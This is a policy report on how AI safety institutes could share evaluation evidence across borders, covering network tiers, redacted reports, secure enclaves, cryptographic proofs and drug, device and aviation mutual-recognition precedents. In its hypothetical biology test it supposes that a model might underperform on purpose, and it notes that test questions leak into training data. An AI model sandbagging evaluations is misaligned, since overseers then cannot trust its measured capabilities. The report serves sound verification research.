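Adan, Guest and Araujo, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that the Network sort its members into three tiers. Core members would be countries with established institutes. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares, so they would need strong cyber security. Associate members, whose AI safety work is at an early stage, would join working groups and see selected material but not vote. Observers, such as companies, universities and international organisations, would contribute to particular projects.

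Under one proposal, the network would have a small secretariat with permanent British and American staff and one to three rotating members. Institutes would exchange sensitive technical details through secure channels like those that financial intelligence units use to share information across borders. Sharing some test results was meant to keep every institute informed even if only a few could test the models.

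Adan and colleagues advise against having developers give the whole Network sensitive information or early access to models. They think some of the information would be unsuitable even for certain core members, because it could help others copy a dangerous model. Companies may also want to choose who receives it, since members have different powers and the EU AI Office can regulate companies. The Network also cannot put pressure on a company as its home government can.

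China is the hardest case for membership. It develops some of the world's most capable models and has shown interest in cooperating on AI safety, so a Network without it lacks information on an important source of risk. But the United States worries that China will misuse AI. Adan and colleagues suggest associate membership, or observer status for particular scientists and organisations such as the Shanghai AI Lab. In 2023, Britain similarly invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at its AI Safety Summit.

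*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that joint work on tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could reveal national secrets. It suggests that shared protocols and ways of verifying what others are doing with AI may be better suited to cooperation between rivals. As a precedent, it cites the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Network's published guidance on testing can similarly be shared without revealing secrets, and China can already read it. Membership would matter more for unpublished findings, but Washington is unlikely to agree to share those, given CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence.

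Companies know more than anyone about how their models work, so they could help write common testing standards. But if they helped set the Network's priorities, they could shape the testing of their own products. Adan and colleagues would admit them only as observers, only to working groups that need their expertise, and possibly only if they have kept their public promises on safety.

A tiered Network could leave poorer countries in a permanent second class. Kenya's AI envoy, Philip Thigo, made a related complaint, though not about the tier proposal, when researchers launched a separate safety network for the Global South. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that he called the new network "timely but also late" because Global South countries had been structurally excluded from discussions of AI safety. He also noted that Kenya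 was the international Network's only member from the Global South. Under the proposed criteria, Kenya might well become an associate, which could take part in some of the Network's discussions but not vote on its decisions.

Kenya's record in the joint exercises is a good argument against giving it less information, since the Network could lose its help. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise and reviewed the answers in Kiswahili. In the second exercise, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, and a richer institute without Kiswahili speakers would have struggled to check that.

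Some inequality in access is hard to avoid, because nobody should send a pathogen transcript to an institute that cannot protect it. Informal tiers already exist, since Britain and the United States exchange findings that the other eight members do not see. The members could make this fairer by keeping equal votes and sharing sensitive files with any institute that meets a published standard for secrecy law and cyber security. Kenya could then gain access by meeting the standard, and a rich country with weak protection would have to wait until it met the standard too.

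## Sharing findings without handing over the underlying evidence

A foreign authority often needs an answer more than the underlying evidence. If Kenya's institute wants to know whether a new model can break into a bank's network, UK AISI could tell it without sending any transcripts. The table compares six ways of answering such questions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the receiver takes on trust |
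|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or redacted report | The sender's full report | Conclusions, scores, parts of the text | The sender's testing and its choice of what to leave out |
| Reading on the sender's premises | A visiting official | Notes that the host has approved | That the host produced the whole file |
| Secondment | A member of staff, for months | Know-how, and findings the host clears | That the host didn't steer the visitor away from bad news |
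| Sending the test | The receiver's questions or code | Scores | That the holder ran the test properly and kept no copy of the questions |
| Secure enclave | An encrypted model and encrypted questions | Scores, sometimes the model's answers | The chip maker, the cloud company and any code it couldn't read |
| Cryptographic proof | A secret model and questions the developer can see | A score with a proof | That customers get the same model |

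Only some of these methods avoid the legal restrictions on disclosure. If a British official reads a risk report in the AI Office's building, the Office has disclosed it, so Article 78 applies just as it would if the Office had emailed the report. Reading rooms and secondments reduce the risk of leaks, but the host still needs a legal gateway or the developer's consent. A summary without the confidential details may need neither. When a developer lets a foreign institute test its model directly, no authority has to disclose anything, though the developer's home government may still object.

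### Summaries and redacted reports

UK AISI could describe one hacking test at several levels of detail. The shortest version would include only the finding that the model can complete a simple attack on a company network without help. A longer one would add the score, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. The fullest would be the report with the attack techniques blacked out. Intelligence agencies do much the same with "tear-line" reports, in which the text below a marked line omits sources and methods so that more people can read it. An institute could use Thurnherr's sorting of information by sensitivity to help decide who gets which version.

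Writing a good summary takes time. When the security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service that runs AI on users' private data, it spent 15 of its 100 person-days on the public summary. A small institute would notice the extra work if five partners each wanted a different version.

Readers of a summary depend on the writer's judgment about what matters. If the writer dismisses an odd result as a fault in the test, the readers may never learn of it. For example, NIST's summary of the o1 tests gives a hacking score that differs from the one in the full report, and an institute that had only the summary would have had no reason to question it. A redacted report at least shows where something is missing, but the missing part may be the one the reader needs. That could have been true of the factory reports that the FDA used to redact for European inspectors.

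The receiving authority can rely less on the sender by choosing some of the evidence it sees. It could submit its questions before anyone writes the summary, then pick, for example, three out of 400 transcripts at random for the sender to redact and share. The sender couldn't select only reassuring transcripts, although it could still refuse to share the ones requested.

### Reading and working at the sender's office

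An official who reads the full file can follow up anything that looks strange. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes controls for companies' own auditors that would also suit visiting officials. Under these controls, readers use a virtual desktop on a separate network, with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled, and the system logs everything they do. They have to go to a secure room at the developer's headquarters to see the most sensitive material, such as details of newly found vulnerabilities.

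Companies and competition agencies also use "clean teams". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines these as people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. An authority could similarly send readers who do no enforcement work. UK AISI might then let AI Office staff read a file without fearing that it would lead to a fine. The Office would gain less, though, because its readers couldn't tell their enforcement colleagues what they had learned.

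A secondment lasts long enough for the visitor to learn how the host runs its tests and which results its staff distrust. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic similarly found that sustained work, with daily contact at critical times, uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations could.

Staff on secondment mostly bring home know-how. Britain and Canada are considering staff exchanges. Under rules like those for the FDA's visiting scientists, a Canadian on such an exchange could help test an unreleased model in London but could not report the result to Ottawa without permission. Hosts may also exclude visitors from weapons-related tests. Bucknall and colleagues' warning about leaks from such tests concerned rival states, but a cautious host might be just as wary of allies, whose institutes most need the results.

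### Sending the test to the evidence

A foreign institute can also send the holder a question to run against the evidence. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how this works with PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined. A researcher proposes a question, the owner of the system approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI used PySyft to examine a language model's unpublished training data, according to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*.

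Authorities could do the same with transcripts. Japan's institute could learn how often a model refused during UK AISI's tests by sending UK AISI a short program that counts refusals and returns one number. For more complicated questions, the institutes might use Transect, UK AISI's open-source tool for following an agent's work and checking an evaluator's interpretation against the transcript. Japan's institute would still have to trust UK AISI to run the program on every transcript.

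Most outside tests of closed models already work in a similar way, because the institute sends its questions to the developer's servers and gets the model's answers back. The drawback is that the developer can read the questions. Developers promise not to log them, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that contracts can't rule out an accidental leak into training data. It cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models studied.

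### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that runs a program on data the computer's owner can't see. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

The chip also makes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it, a step called attestation. The developer and the institute each compare it with the fingerprint they expect. If anybody has altered the software, the fingerprints won't match, and neither side uploads anything. If they match, the developer uploads its encrypted model and the institute uploads its encrypted questions. The program puts the questions to the model, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

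Both sides must approve the program first, because a malicious program could hide pieces of the model in its output. But each side may have code that it doesn't want the other to read. OpenMined's software lets them black out parts of their code, and the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### Trials of enclaves, 2024 to 2026

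In 2024 OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, using an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the trial. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for UK AISI's secret questions. The two organisations went through these steps:

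1. Each put its asset on its own server, along with a fake version that had the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using only the fakes.
3. Both organisations read the code, checked the enclave and gave their approval.
4. The real model and questions moved to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the test ran.
5. The researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

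The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so most of the time went on getting people to agree. The researcher could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. Everything in the trial was public, so neither organisation had to trust the enclave with a real secret.

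*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors outside an enclave, and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The lack of a GPU accounts for a little under half of the difference in cost between the enclave and the GPU, and the rest came from the larger machine that the enclave needed.

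Enclaves with GPUs slow computation much less. In June 2026 the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs in enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7 percent, and that the model ran about a third slower when the testers also recorded its internal workings. Both writers work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves. Recording these workings matters because tests that examine only a model's answers can miss hidden risks, as Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

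The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model from 2025, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, an American nonprofit that audits AI, used reserve questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

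Trask and colleagues' *Double Blind Evals* reports no scores, but it describes several limits. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. The model ran on a single GPU, while the largest models need many. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. An enclave should protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company was also the developer from which AVERI was hiding its questions. AVERI accepted this arrangement, but an institute testing models for biological weapons risks might insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result.

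Enclaves can also have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in one AI service built on enclaves, eight of them serious. One would have let a malicious insider at Meta load harmful code after the chip had taken its fingerprint. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* examined the same combination of Intel and NVIDIA chips as the Gemini trial, also on Google's cloud. The basic protections worked as intended, but CENSUS found weaknesses that still need fixing.

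Hostile states are a harder case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure evaluation as nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but expresses doubt that existing chips could withstand an attacker with a government's resources. Enclaves therefore look more suitable for sharing between allies, who mainly need protection against carelessness and curiosity.

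### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. A developer could use one to prove that its secret model got a particular score, and nobody would have to trust a chip maker.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that prevents cheating through the order of its steps. The auditor first chooses how to measure the model. The developer then publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor sends the test texts only after that. The developer runs the model on them and returns the score with a proof, which the auditor can check in less than half a second. The developer can't switch to a better-behaved model or train the original on the test texts, because the proof would no longer match the commitment.

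For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the commitment takes between 138 and 206 seconds and the proof between 41 and 59 seconds. At 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 131 seconds. Commitment time grows roughly in proportion to model size, so committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half on the single GPU that Liang and colleagues used. The developer would need to do this only once per version.

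These figures are for a text of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Liang and colleagues calculated them by adding up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data. An agent's attempt at a cyberattack can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so proving a whole attempt would take far longer. The proof also applies to a rounded copy of the model's weights, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a broad guarantee of safety.

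*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one complete run of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it proves only the values along a path through the network. This method presumably gives a weaker guarantee, and its proof includes some of the model's weights, which a developer may not want to reveal.

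Even with these measures, the developer sees the questions because it has to run the model on them. The institute gets a score it can trust, but it can't reuse the questions.

### Hypothetical: checking a biology claim without the model or the questions

Suppose an American developer claims that its new model answers at most 20 percent of expert questions about growing dangerous viruses. Japan's institute wants to check this with 200 unpublished questions, but it won't hand them over, and the developer won't hand over the model. Testing the model on the developer's own servers would expose the questions, as would a zero-knowledge proof, so the remaining option is to run the test in an enclave.

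The two sides rent an enclave from a cloud company that neither of them owns. The institute sends ten harmless questions about growing yeast so that both sides can check that the program works. They agree that only four numbers will leave the enclave: how many answers were right, how many were wrong, how many times the model refused, and how many answers broke off early.

On the first run, the model gets 22 questions right and refuses 130. The low score mostly reflects the safeguards, so the institute asks for a version without them. On the second run, the model refuses 3 questions and gets 36 right, or 18 percent, which seems to support the claim.

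But the institute can't tell whether 18 percent is the best the model can do. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed version scored 58.9 percent. They quote 66.7 percent for Llama when the prompt included five worked examples. A much smaller gain would take the biology score past 20 percent. The model might also have misread the question format or underperformed on purpose, and the institute could not detect either from four numbers.

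Somebody has to read the answers to find out. The developer could let the enclave send them to Japan, as Google let AVERI read Gemini's. But some answers might contain usable instructions for growing a virus, and American export controls might cover them. Alternatively, two Japanese officials could read them in a secure room and leave with only a judgment on whether the test was fair. The room couldn't be at the developer's offices, because the answers would give away the questions. CAISI could provide one, if Japan trusted it with the questions.

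The institute would also want to know that customers get the model it tested. The enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights, but the institute can check the product against it only if the developer also serves customers from an enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. Otherwise the institute has to rely on the developer's assurance that the two models are the same.

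## Mutual recognition of another authority's inspections and tests

Under mutual recognition, two authorities agree to accept each other's inspections or tests in place of their own. This goes further than reliance, in which an authority uses a foreign assessment as one input and may still repeat the work. If the EU and the UK recognised each other's AI tests, the AI Office could act on a UK AISI result without retesting the model.

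Drug regulators found that mutual recognition increased the need to share confidential evidence, at least at first, because neither side would trust the other's inspectors without reading their reports. Once an authority accepts the other's conclusions, it may no longer need the files behind them.

### The agreement on drug factories

Drug regulators inspect factories for compliance with good manufacturing practice, the rules on equipment, ingredients, record-keeping and testing. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), the FDA and European authorities sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even when the factory had a strong record.

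The EU and the US first agreed to recognise each other's factory inspections in 1998, but never fully carried out the agreement. Arnold & Porter's *Impact of the EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement on Pharmaceutical Product Inspections* (2017) notes that the agreement's annex on medicines contained two definitions of good manufacturing practice. The two sides had apparently promised to accept each other's inspections without deciding what inspectors should check.

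The United States and the European Union replaced the annex in 2017. *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) uses a single definition for a foreign authority that the Americans call "capable" and the Europeans call "equivalent". The authority's inspections must give the other side enough information to judge whether a factory meets that side's rules, but its procedures don't have to be identical to the other side's.

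The annex defines accepting a foreign inspection document as relying on its factual findings. If French inspectors report mould in a room where a factory fills syringes, the FDA can treat the mould as established without sending its own inspectors. The FDA still decides how to respond, and the consequences could differ from those in the EU. An EU statement of non-compliance takes the factory's products off the European market, whereas an FDA warning letter only notifies the company of violations.

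### How the FDA assessed 28 countries

EU law sets the rules for drug factories, but national authorities carry out the inspections, with some discretion over how. The FDA therefore assessed each country separately. From 2014 it sent experts to observe the EU's own audits, in which officials from some member states check another's inspectorate. The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Agrees to Share Full Inspection Reports With the European Union* describes one in which British and Norwegian officials audited Sweden's inspectorate. The FDA observed 13 more before concluding the agreement.

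The audits used 78 indicators. Each inspectorate then had to send the FDA:

- the audit report, with the documents that the auditors had cited for the most important indicators
- four of its inspection reports
- the training files of the inspectors who had written them
- a questionnaire on conflicts of interest
- its procedures for training inspectors and finalising reports
- an inventory of the factories it oversaw.

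The FDA judged this material against seven criteria. An authority must have the legal power to inspect, have and use enough resources, employ trained inspectors, handle conflicts of interest, assess and reduce risks, oversee the factories in its territory, and be able to act against dangerous products. Two FDA teams each assessed one country at a time and had 70 days to decide once the documents had been translated into English.

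The terms of the annex put pressure on the FDA to finish its assessments. Recognition could not start until the FDA had approved eight inspectorates, and the whole annex would lapse on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not assessed every member state whose papers were complete. The FDA approved the first eight on 1 November 2017 and the last, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline.

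Some approvals were partial. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* excludes sterile products from its recognition of Malta's inspections of human medicines. For Slovakia, it covers only factories that make nothing except chemically synthesised active ingredients for oral medicines. An AI authority could likewise recognise a foreign institute's hacking tests but not its biology tests.

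The European side assessed only the FDA. It audited the agency, compared the two sets of rules and finished in June 2017.

### Why recognition needed the confidentiality commitments

An assessor can't judge an inspector from a report with the main findings blacked out. The reports that European inspectorates sent to the FDA described manufacturing processes in detail, so the FDA had to be able to protect them. Sharing in this direction already worked. NovaMedica reported in 2016 that the FDA had been receiving unredacted European reports for years.

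The FDA could not share the same kind of information in return until it signed the August 2017 commitment with the EMA and the European Commission. The EU had already approved the FDA, so its assessment did not depend on the commitment, but recognition did, because European officials needed to see the American inspectors' factual findings they had to rely on. The FDA calls the ability to share information, and inspection reports in particular, the "foundation" of the agreement.

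*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) lists the work the FDA had to complete, including audits, checks on conflicts of interest and separate commitments with national regulators. The FDA has now certified that all the EU's national governments can protect trade secrets.

### After an inspectorate is approved

When the importing side requests a report on a factory whose products are already on sale, the approved inspectorate must send it within 30 days. If the report leaves a question open, the importing side can ask the inspectorate to go back and look at a particular issue. The inspectorate has 15 days to answer. If it declines, the importing side can send its own inspectors.

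Either side can also inspect a factory on the other's territory whenever it considers this necessary to protect health, although the annex treats such visits as exceptions. It must give written notice, and local inspectors may join the visit. An authority can reject a particular report, for example because it contains inconsistencies or because defective products have since been found, but must explain why.

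If one side loses trust in a whole inspectorate on the other side, it can suspend recognition of that inspectorate, giving its reasons in writing. Reports from before the suspension normally remain valid. To prevent a gradual decline, each inspectorate is audited every five or six years, and the FDA may observe the audit.

The two sides have extended the agreement slowly. It began covering veterinary medicines in May 2023 for 16 member states, and the FDA finished assessing the rest on 29 May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The two sides have not yet decided whether to include human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, which they were due to consider by July 2022. The agreement still excludes blood, tissues and advanced therapies such as gene treatments.

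Since October 2025, national authorities in the EU have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries, such as India, if they judge the risk acceptable. They decide case by case and may postpone their own inspection. The agreement at first covered factories on each side's own territory, and extending it to third countries took eight years.

### How many inspections it has saved

In 2019 the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25 percent, according to the trade article *MRA*, which quotes the agency's annual report. By December 2019 the FDA had postponed 157 European inspections after reviewing material from its partners. European authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for them.

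The number of foreign inspections the FDA uses has grown since. Another trade article, *Despite MRA*, gives 144 for 2022 and 187 for 2023, and the FDA reported 198 for the 2024 financial year. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counted 392 routine inspections for 2025, with 368 listed under the EU and 24 under Britain. Part of that jump may come from a different way of counting. The 2025 report covers animal medicines as well as human ones, and doesn't make clear whether all 368 inspections took place in European factories.

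Recognising another authority's inspection also doesn't always save the FDA one of its own, because it might never have visited some of those factories. The agency still inspected 227 drug and device makers in the EU in 2025. The agreement doesn't cover devices, and work on extending it to inspections before a drug's approval has been on hold since about 2021.

These figures measure saved effort but don't show whether medicines became safer or whether the FDA found more problems in the factories it visited instead. Abdoo reports that a committee of the US National Academies, which the FDA had asked to study such agreements worldwide, found surprisingly little data on how well they work.

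### One audit for five regulators

In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, by contrast, private auditors inspect manufacturers. One audit of a manufacturer's quality system serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The program began full operation in the late 2010s after a pilot.

The manufacturer chooses an auditing organisation from an approved list and pays it. According to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), auditors come every year, with a full audit every third year and partial audits in between. The manufacturer can't object to the individual auditor the organisation sends. It has 15 days to propose a remedy for each fault and 30 days to show that it has dealt with the most serious ones.

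An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The five regulators try to counter this by jointly assessing the auditing organisations on a four-year cycle. They visit the organisations' offices and watch, without helping, as their auditors inspect factories. Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5 on a common scale and write their findings on a standard form. They must alert the regulators within five working days if they find fraud, a threat to public health or a grade 5 fault.

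The auditors upload their reports to a secure online platform that the five regulators share. Affiliate members, which include Kenya and South Korea, can see which sites take part but have to ask the manufacturer for the report itself, according to Bouchra (2026). A regulator outside the program can also ask the manufacturer, or it can request a particular report from a member with which it has a confidentiality agreement.

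FDA's *MDSAP Medical Device Regulatory Audit Reports* distinguishes the certificate, which only attests that the manufacturer met the requirements, from the report, which contains much of the evidence. The five regulators use them differently:

| Regulator | What it accepts the audit for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Part of the evidence for allowing a device on the market | The audit must have covered Australian rules |
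| Brazil | The manufacturing certificate that higher-risk devices need | Not after a failed Brazilian inspection, until the manufacturer passes a new one |
| Canada | A licence for all but the lowest-risk devices, for which it requires the audit | The manufacturer has to take part |
| Japan | A waiver of its site visit, or less paperwork | Japan can still visit, and some products don't qualify |
| United States | A substitute for routine FDA inspections | The FDA still investigates suspected problems and inspects before approving the riskiest devices |

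The American limits are stricter for enforcement. Auditors describe evidence in their reports but don't have to collect it, so the FDA uses the reports only for advisory steps such as warning letters. The FDA has to inspect the factory itself before it can go to court.

Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, counts 7,357 sites participating in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) and 15 auditing organisations. Auditors carried out 31,426 audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025. At the workshop where Ishibashi spoke, an FDA official put the number of sites at 7,646 and said participants accounted for 37 percent of device shipments entering the United States in 2025. In a 2024 survey in Japan, 85 percent of respondents had reduced on-site audits, but only 67.5 percent saw a financial benefit.

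Canada's requirement explains some of this uptake, since manufacturers must meet it to sell most devices there. In South Korea, which joined as an affiliate, use is voluntary. The Korean regulator received 54 of the program's reports or certificates in 2025 and waived 40 initial site visits as a result. It still sends inspectors if the audit found one fault of the highest grade or two of the second-highest.

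### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have recognised each other's work for decades. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft, and foreign authorities then validate the certificate, usually after a shorter review that concentrates on new or unusual features. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate the same month.

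Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor activated flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to help its own experts examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2019 this panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported that Boeing had not presented its MCAS flight control system to the FAA as one complete function. The company had made the system more powerful during development without updating all the certification documents. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but separate groups of officials had each received only part of the information, and none of them could easily see what the changes meant. The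 panel thought that FAA staff would probably have examined the system more closely if they had known the details.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf.

Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA could hardly have learned from it what the FAA itself had not understood. EASA did find during its own validation that in some conditions the pilots' electric switches could not adjust the aircraft's trim, so they would have to turn a wheel by hand. It accepted this on the basis that training would cover it. But EASA says it left MCAS to the FAA because nobody had presented the system to it as critical to safety.

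Pilots didn't learn about MCAS either. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. As a result, the group deleted MCAS from the final version of its report, and airlines' manuals left it out.

Europe stopped deferring to the FAA after the second crash. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then refused to leave approval of Boeing's repairs to the FAA, reviewed flight controls beyond MCAS and flew its own tests in September 2020. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some extra conditions, and said it would look more closely at Boeing's later aircraft. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA.

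EASA had the right to check everything from the beginning, but it didn't check MCAS because it never received the information that should have prompted it to look. A right of independent inspection is therefore of little use if the receiving authority sees only the conclusions. This is a greater problem for AI, because developers write many of the documents on which institutes base their tests.

### What recognition would require of AI institutes

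Drug and device regulators accept each other's inspections and tests because they apply broadly the same standards, have assessed each other's inspectors, can read the reports and can still carry out their own inspections. AI safety institutes only partly meet these conditions.

**Shared standards.** The Network's guidance so far covers only part of testing, and its members have not agreed on what result would make a model unsafe, whereas factory inspectors have a common view of when mould in a filling room is unsafe. The drug agreement lets each side draw its own conclusion from shared facts, which suggests that this gap is less of an obstacle than it looks. If UK AISI reported that a model completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts with its safeguards off, the AI Office could accept that as a fact and decide under EU law whether the model was too risky. It would need to know the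 settings and how much help the model received, since the institutes' joint tests showed that such choices change scores.

No AI institute appears to have formally assessed another's competence. If the EU applied the FDA's seven criteria to UK AISI, the institute would do well on trained staff and resources but fail on the power to inspect, oversight of companies in its territory and the ability to act against a dangerous product. Those criteria suit regulators. A list for testing bodies could leave out such powers, but would have to cover the security of their computers, which the FDA's list doesn't mention.

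Such assessments took the FDA almost five years, from its first observed audits to the last approval, even though it had common European rules to build on. If each of the Network's ten members assessed the other nine, there would be 90 assessments. Joint assessments like those in the device program would reduce this to ten. Visiting assessors could watch an institute run a test from start to finish and read the logs afterwards. The Network's joint exercises were partly practice for this.

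Congress gave the FDA separate powers to recognise foreign inspections and to share trade secrets from its own inspections with foreign regulators. CAISI seems to have neither power, and the AI Office appears to have no confidentiality arrangement with a foreign regulator. An AI recognition agreement made now would leave each side accepting conclusions it couldn't examine, much as EASA did with the FAA's findings on MCAS.

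The FDA can insist on inspecting a French factory itself because it can keep the factory's products out of the United States. The AI Office has similar leverage over models sold in the EU, but AI institutes usually have none. If CAISI had declared a new model safe in late September 2026, while UK AISI had no early access to American models, UK AISI would have had to rely on CAISI's finding or wait for the release.

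A factory inspection describes a way of working that may stay the same for years, but a test result describes one version of a model, and developers release new versions often. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later. Developers also change models between the test and the launch, as Boeing changed MCAS after describing it to the FAA. A recognised result should therefore identify the exact version and lapse when the developer changes the model or weakens its safeguards.

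A developer's procedures change more slowly than its models. An audit could check whether the developer tests every new version before release, reports incidents promptly and protects its model weights. The device program is similar in that it examines how a manufacturer works and doesn't approve each product. Several governments could accept the same audit, so the developer would disclose its procedures to only one auditor. The audit would not show how dangerous a particular model was, so governments would still need tests of the models themselves.

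### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already provides for one kind of recognition. Before companies can sell certain high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, an independent organisation called a notified body may have to check that the systems meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 39, an organisation from outside the EU can do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and it meets the requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements, but the EU doesn't appear to have made one for AI.

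Article 39 of the EU AI Act would do little to help authorities exchange evidence about the most capable models. It covers private assessors of high-risk systems, not government institutes, and most makers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems. General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the Act, which has no equivalent provision.

UK AISI's findings could reach the AI Office by a less formal route. In many cases, the Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable models to have independent outsiders test them and to describe the results in the model report. A developer could commission a test from an outside organisation that UK AISI also trusts, and give both authorities the report. The AI Office could still repeat the test.

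No government appears to have proposed a mutual recognition agreement for tests of general-purpose models in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* contains the nearest private proposal, a four-level scale that grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Governments could use such a scale to agree on which audits they would accept from each other. They would still have to decide who checks the auditors. The five device regulators check theirs jointly, using powers that most AI institutes don't have.
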